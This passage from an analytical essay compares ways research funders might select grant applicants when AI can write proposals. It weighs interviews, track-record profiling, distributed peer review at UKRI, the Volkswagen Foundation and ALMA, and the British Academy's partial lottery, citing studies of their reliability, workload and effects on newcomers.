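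An interviewer can ask why an applicant chose one method over another and tell whether they understand the answer they give. Interviews recover some of the information that written proposals no longer provide, but they take far too long to use on everyone. If three people interviewed each of UKRI's 16,000 applicants for half an hour, they would spend a combined 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. Interviews are therefore practical only for finalists, who have to be chosen some other way.

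Interviews also have to be held in person, or at least under supervision, to establish who is talking and whether software is helping. This makes them harder for people who are disabled, live far away or care for someone. The Medical Research Council covers travel and caring costs, makes adjustments, offers virtual interviews where appropriate and promises to monitor outcomes for disparities, according to UKRI's *Improving MRC funding through continued community engagement*. An interview can also restore a language barrier that chatbots had lowered, because a second-language speaker who had help with the proposal must answer without it. A live test, such as an hour of supervised programming, depends less on fluent speech but takes just as much of the candidate's time.

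Rees and Wilsdon think funders should rely more on what applicants have already done. They advise against clamping down on AI-written proposals, because a ban would be almost impossible to enforce. According to RoRI's summary of their *Nature* article, funders could instead use AI to build a profile of each applicant from several perspectives. Funders could also shortlist people whose records match the claims in their applications, or use software to look for signs of novelty and likely impact. At a June seminar, described in RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, they argued that assessment should shift towards what AI agents can't simulate, such as a track record of delivering great ideas.

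A panel could review a profile like this quickly, and it would be hard to fake under an invented name. But a record also reflects luck. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, the paper that collected the NeurIPS submission figures, simulates rules that limit entry by authors who have never had a paper accepted. Its simulated reviewers are about as inconsistent as those at NeurIPS. After three simulated rounds, authors with an acceptance are on average only about a tenth of a standard deviation abler than those without one. Under a rule modelled on the one the AI conference ICLR has adopted for 2027, authors in their first round lead 76% of the blocked papers, though they make up only 29% of all authors.

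The simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else, and it counts a single acceptance as a record. A selector would surely learn more from ten years of good papers. But the effects of luck in early decisions can last. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt of young Dutch researchers whose applications had scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that research made possible by the first grant explained the winners' advantage, so the grant itself seems to have impressed later panels.

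AI can inflate a record too. Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in two years, so an AI profile that gave credit for the number of papers would partly measure how much its subject used AI. One based on what each paper contributed would be more useful, but a person or program would have to assess the papers, which journals are struggling to do.

### Asking the applicants to review

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies must assess some of the other applications. If each proposal needs ten reviews and each applicant writes ten, the work per person is the same whether 500 or 5,000 people apply. Reviewing also makes entering more work, but unlike the computing puzzles that Dwork and Naor proposed, it produces reviews the organiser needs. One British scheme requires applicants to review up to five other applications, usually within three or four weeks, according to its *Distributed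 peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*.

The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, found that distributed review shortened the time to a decision by 53–65% compared with typical UKRI calls (*A year in metascience (2025)*). The same reduction would cut the current median of 195 days to between 68 and 92 days, so distributed review alone could almost meet UKRI's target in the calls it suits. The government plans to extend it to all of UKRI's research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

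The best test of whether applicants choose well comes from the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, which put 140 proposals through both distributed review and its usual panel. The 323 applicants, many of them in teams, each scored four or five proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that the applicants chose ten winners and the panel chose eleven, with only three proposals in common. Two random draws would have shared fewer than one on average, so the two methods agreed more than chance would predict, but only weakly.

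Neither list is the right answer, and the applicants' choices were unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners won again. A new set of applicants would probably have chosen even fewer of the same winners, because the resampling reused the same reviews. Differences between reviewers, such as how generous they were, accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals accounted for only 9%.

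The two methods agreed better at an earlier stage. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) report in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* that nine of the ten winners the applicants chose had also reached the panel's shortlist. The foundation's staff had drawn up that shortlist, so the overlap is mildly encouraging for UKRI's staff triage too, although it would mean little if the shortlist was long. One UKRI research council has already combined the two methods in its £5 million Pioneer Awards, where applicants identified the most competitive proposals and an expert panel then assessed them, according to UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*.

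Much of the benefit seems to come from having more reviewers. In the British trial, a measure of consistency that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at r, the reliability of an average of n scores is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If r is 0.2, as in the study of 4,000 social science proposals, this gives 0.43 for three reviewers and 0.69 for nine. Applicants therefore seem to disagree about as much as ordinary reviewers do, but a funder can get nine of them to review each proposal. Coe notes in *Metascience comes of age* that finding that many reviewers is otherwise exceptionally hard.

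The extra reading takes applicants' time. Each Volkswagen proposal received a median of 12.3 hours of review, compared with 45 minutes to four hours in the panel process. For 140 proposals, that is roughly 1,700 hours instead of 560 at most, or about five hours for each applicant, including the great majority who won nothing. Applicants did get more feedback, and 88% of those surveyed in the British trial said that taking part had improved their grant writing. But 66% of respondents had doubted that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application, according to Coe.

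Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. Benson Marshall and colleagues saw no sign that this was widespread, and the foundation discarded extreme scores. They suggest splitting applicants into two pools, so that nobody reviews a direct competitor. Someone who entered under several names would get several votes, so distributed review needs a reliable identity check. It also works less well if applicants use a chatbot to write their reviews, since reviewing then takes almost no effort and the funder indirectly gets AI review.

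### What happened at ALMA

ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has used distributed review on a much larger scale. By 2019 its review panels needed 158 members, each of whom read about 100 proposals. Since 2021, each proposal's leader has named a team member to rank ten other proposals, and ALMA automatically rejects the proposal of any team that doesn't submit its reviews. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the two systems across more than 20,000 proposals and found that both favoured broadly the same kinds of project and applicant.

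The main exception was people who had applied in every round since the observatory opened. Panels ranked them above average, and distributed review greatly reduced that advantage, though first-time applicants still ranked below average. ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so either change could be responsible for the reduction. With names hidden, newcomers' low ranks can't come simply from reviewers recognising a famous name. Newcomers may have weaker projects, or know less about how to write for this telescope.

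About 26% of proposals received the best possible rank from one individual reviewer and the worst from another, although panel members had disagreed to a similar extent before their discussions. Applicants rated most written comments as adequate or better, regardless of the reviewer's career stage, but rated 10% as low in quality.

ALMA also avoided the growth in applications. It received 1,707 proposals under distributed review in 2022 and 1,595 in 2025, a fall of 7%, while applications to Rees and Wilsdon's twelve funders rose by 57%. Having to review ten proposals might discourage speculative entries. But the observatory also encouraged larger projects during those years, and only a limited number of astronomers can use such a telescope.

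### Drawing lots

A partial lottery draws winners at random from the entries that reviewers consider good enough. The British Academy began doing this in 2022 for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Its assessors decide only whether each proposal is fundable. About 60% pass, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed again, each proposal that passed had about a one in three chance of an award.

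The lottery attracted many more applications, which rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to over 1,100. ChatGPT appeared soon after the trial began and could have contributed, but applications for the academy's postdoctoral fellowships, whose applicants could also use it, grew by only 14% between 2022 and 2025. Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared the small grants with the academy's fellowships before and after the change and attributed about 500 additional applicants a year to the lottery (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, 2025). Emond works for the academy.

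A lottery makes reading each entry easier but can bring in more entries, because someone who expects to write a sound but not outstanding proposal has little chance in a ranked competition and a decent chance in a draw among all sound proposals. From its 2026–27 round, the British Academy makes people wait at least one full round before resubmitting a failed proposal, according to its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*.

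The mix of applicants also changed. Before the lottery, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards; since then the figures have been 19% and 17%. Their chances relative to other applicants hardly improved, so nearly all of the gain came from more of them applying. Interim figures for all non-white applicants, in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), show a larger improvement in their chances. Their share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards from 19% to 34%, which would mean that applicants in this group used to do worse than average and now do about as well. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said he had not expected the announcement of a lottery itself to attract people who used to rule themselves out.

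The academy also gave grants to universities that it had rarely or never supported before, but the share of awards going outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%. Its assessors still consider applicants' track records when they decide who is fundable, so the draw doesn't help newcomers who fail at that stage.

A lottery ignores what reviewers know about the proposals that pass. Suppose two reviewers score each proposal, their scores correlate at 0.2, and the funder can support a fifth of the proposals. If quality and scores follow bell curves, ranking by average score would fund about 57% of the proposals truly in the top tenth. Rejecting the lowest-scoring 40% and drawing lots among the rest would fund only about 31% of them. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same objection, that a proposal can lose the draw to one that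 is clearly worse.

A narrower draw avoids most of the loss. If the funder accepted the top 15% outright and filled the remaining places by lot from the next 10%, the share of the best proposals it funded would be less than one percentage point lower than under a full ranking. But it would have to rank every proposal first to find that next 10%, so it would save little reading. Coe also points out that if a gap of 0.2 marks between two proposals means nothing, it is hard to say how large a gap has to be before it matters.

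Reviewers' scores carry some information even about rejected work. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, examined 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had more room. The papers with the highest average scores later attracted more citations than a random selection would have. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a random selection, and they ranked nearly eight percentile points lower for citations than those with the best averages. A "golden ticket" would favor these papers by letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel, which is meant to rescue unusual work that gets a low average score. Citations are a crude measure, and Wang could trace them for only about 70% of the papers.

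UKRI left lotteries off its list after its Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of draws near the funding line and concluded that the evidence was too weak to call them highly effective. Such a draw is unlikely to do much, since it affects only proposals that reviewers can hardly tell apart. A lottery held before any review would save far more work. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a German study that associates such a lottery with a higher proportion of women and a lower estimated cost.

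### Letting the machines in

An organiser can also ignore who or what made an entry, but this makes sense only when the organiser wants the result itself. A company that needs a faster algorithm can run every entry and time it. The UK Metascience Unit is holding a competition for AI-driven measures of scientific novelty, and it could test those on old papers whose influence is now known. If a program scores the entries, the organiser can handle ten thousand of them without much trouble, and entrants gain little by using extra identities if only the best entry wins.

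No such test exists for a story or a research plan. A test like this also could not have saved the student game challenge that closed in Australia, because the challenge was meant for children to learn by making the games.

### Who gets in now

People who regret the decline of the open written application argue that it gave those without connections a chance. A new writer could send a story to *Clarkesworld*, and a small charity could write to a trust. There is fairly good evidence that its replacements favour insiders. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation once letters became easy to generate, the Dutch applicants who had narrowly won kept pulling ahead, and in simulation, rules based on past acceptances mainly disadvantage newcomers. Invitation clearly favours insiders too, because selectors cannot invite people they have never heard of.

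The opposing argument is that the open written application was never very open, because it favoured people who wrote fluently in the selector's language, had time to spare or could pay a professional grant writer. The evidence partly supports this for second-language writers. Cowgill and colleagues found that evaluators judged applicants from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those applicants could use ChatGPT, so good candidates had been losing out because of their English. At ALMA, proposals led from East Asia have ranked steadily higher since 2022, but the improvement began with proposals written before ChatGPT's release, so something other than AI writing help must have started it.

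There is more argument than evidence about whether small charities gain or lose. Parker thinks AI could help those with few resources to draft and translate applications, but that richer organisations may gain more because they can pay for better tools, training and time to refine the results. The leader of Curious Learning says AI has cut his charity's costs. But if every charity can apply for half the cost and each applies twice as often, the same number will win. Some of the winners may be new, but Parker offers no data on who they are.

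The argument that disabled applicants lose out when a live written test replaces the proposal is strong, but it also rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Someone who has dyslexia or finds typing painful can dictate rough notes and have a chatbot turn them into a proposal. A live written test takes that help away unless the organiser makes an exception.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because writing help affects who can submit a good application, while track record affects who wins. A researcher who used to lose because of poor English can now write as well as anyone, but if panels respond by giving less weight to writing and more to past grants, she may lose for lack of them. Her gain lasts only if selectors still read for ideas or find another way to give people without a record a chance.

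Rees and Wilsdon recognise this risk. They suggest setting money aside for groups that would otherwise lose out, and want funders to be open about how any profiling works. Trattner and LaRosa reply that setting money aside doesn't settle how anyone builds a record in the first place. Panels would still have to choose among newcomers who all write well and have achieved little so far. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which a funder would judge by how much uncertainty the work would remove, for example about whether a usable dataset can be built.

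The British Academy's £10,000 grants could serve a similar purpose. They also offer a better test than the Dutch study could, because the winners are drawn at random from applicants who pass a threshold. Researchers are following applicants' later work with their consent. If the winners publish more and win larger grants than those who lost the draw, the first grant must have made the difference, and a funder that selects by track record will partly be rewarding earlier luck.
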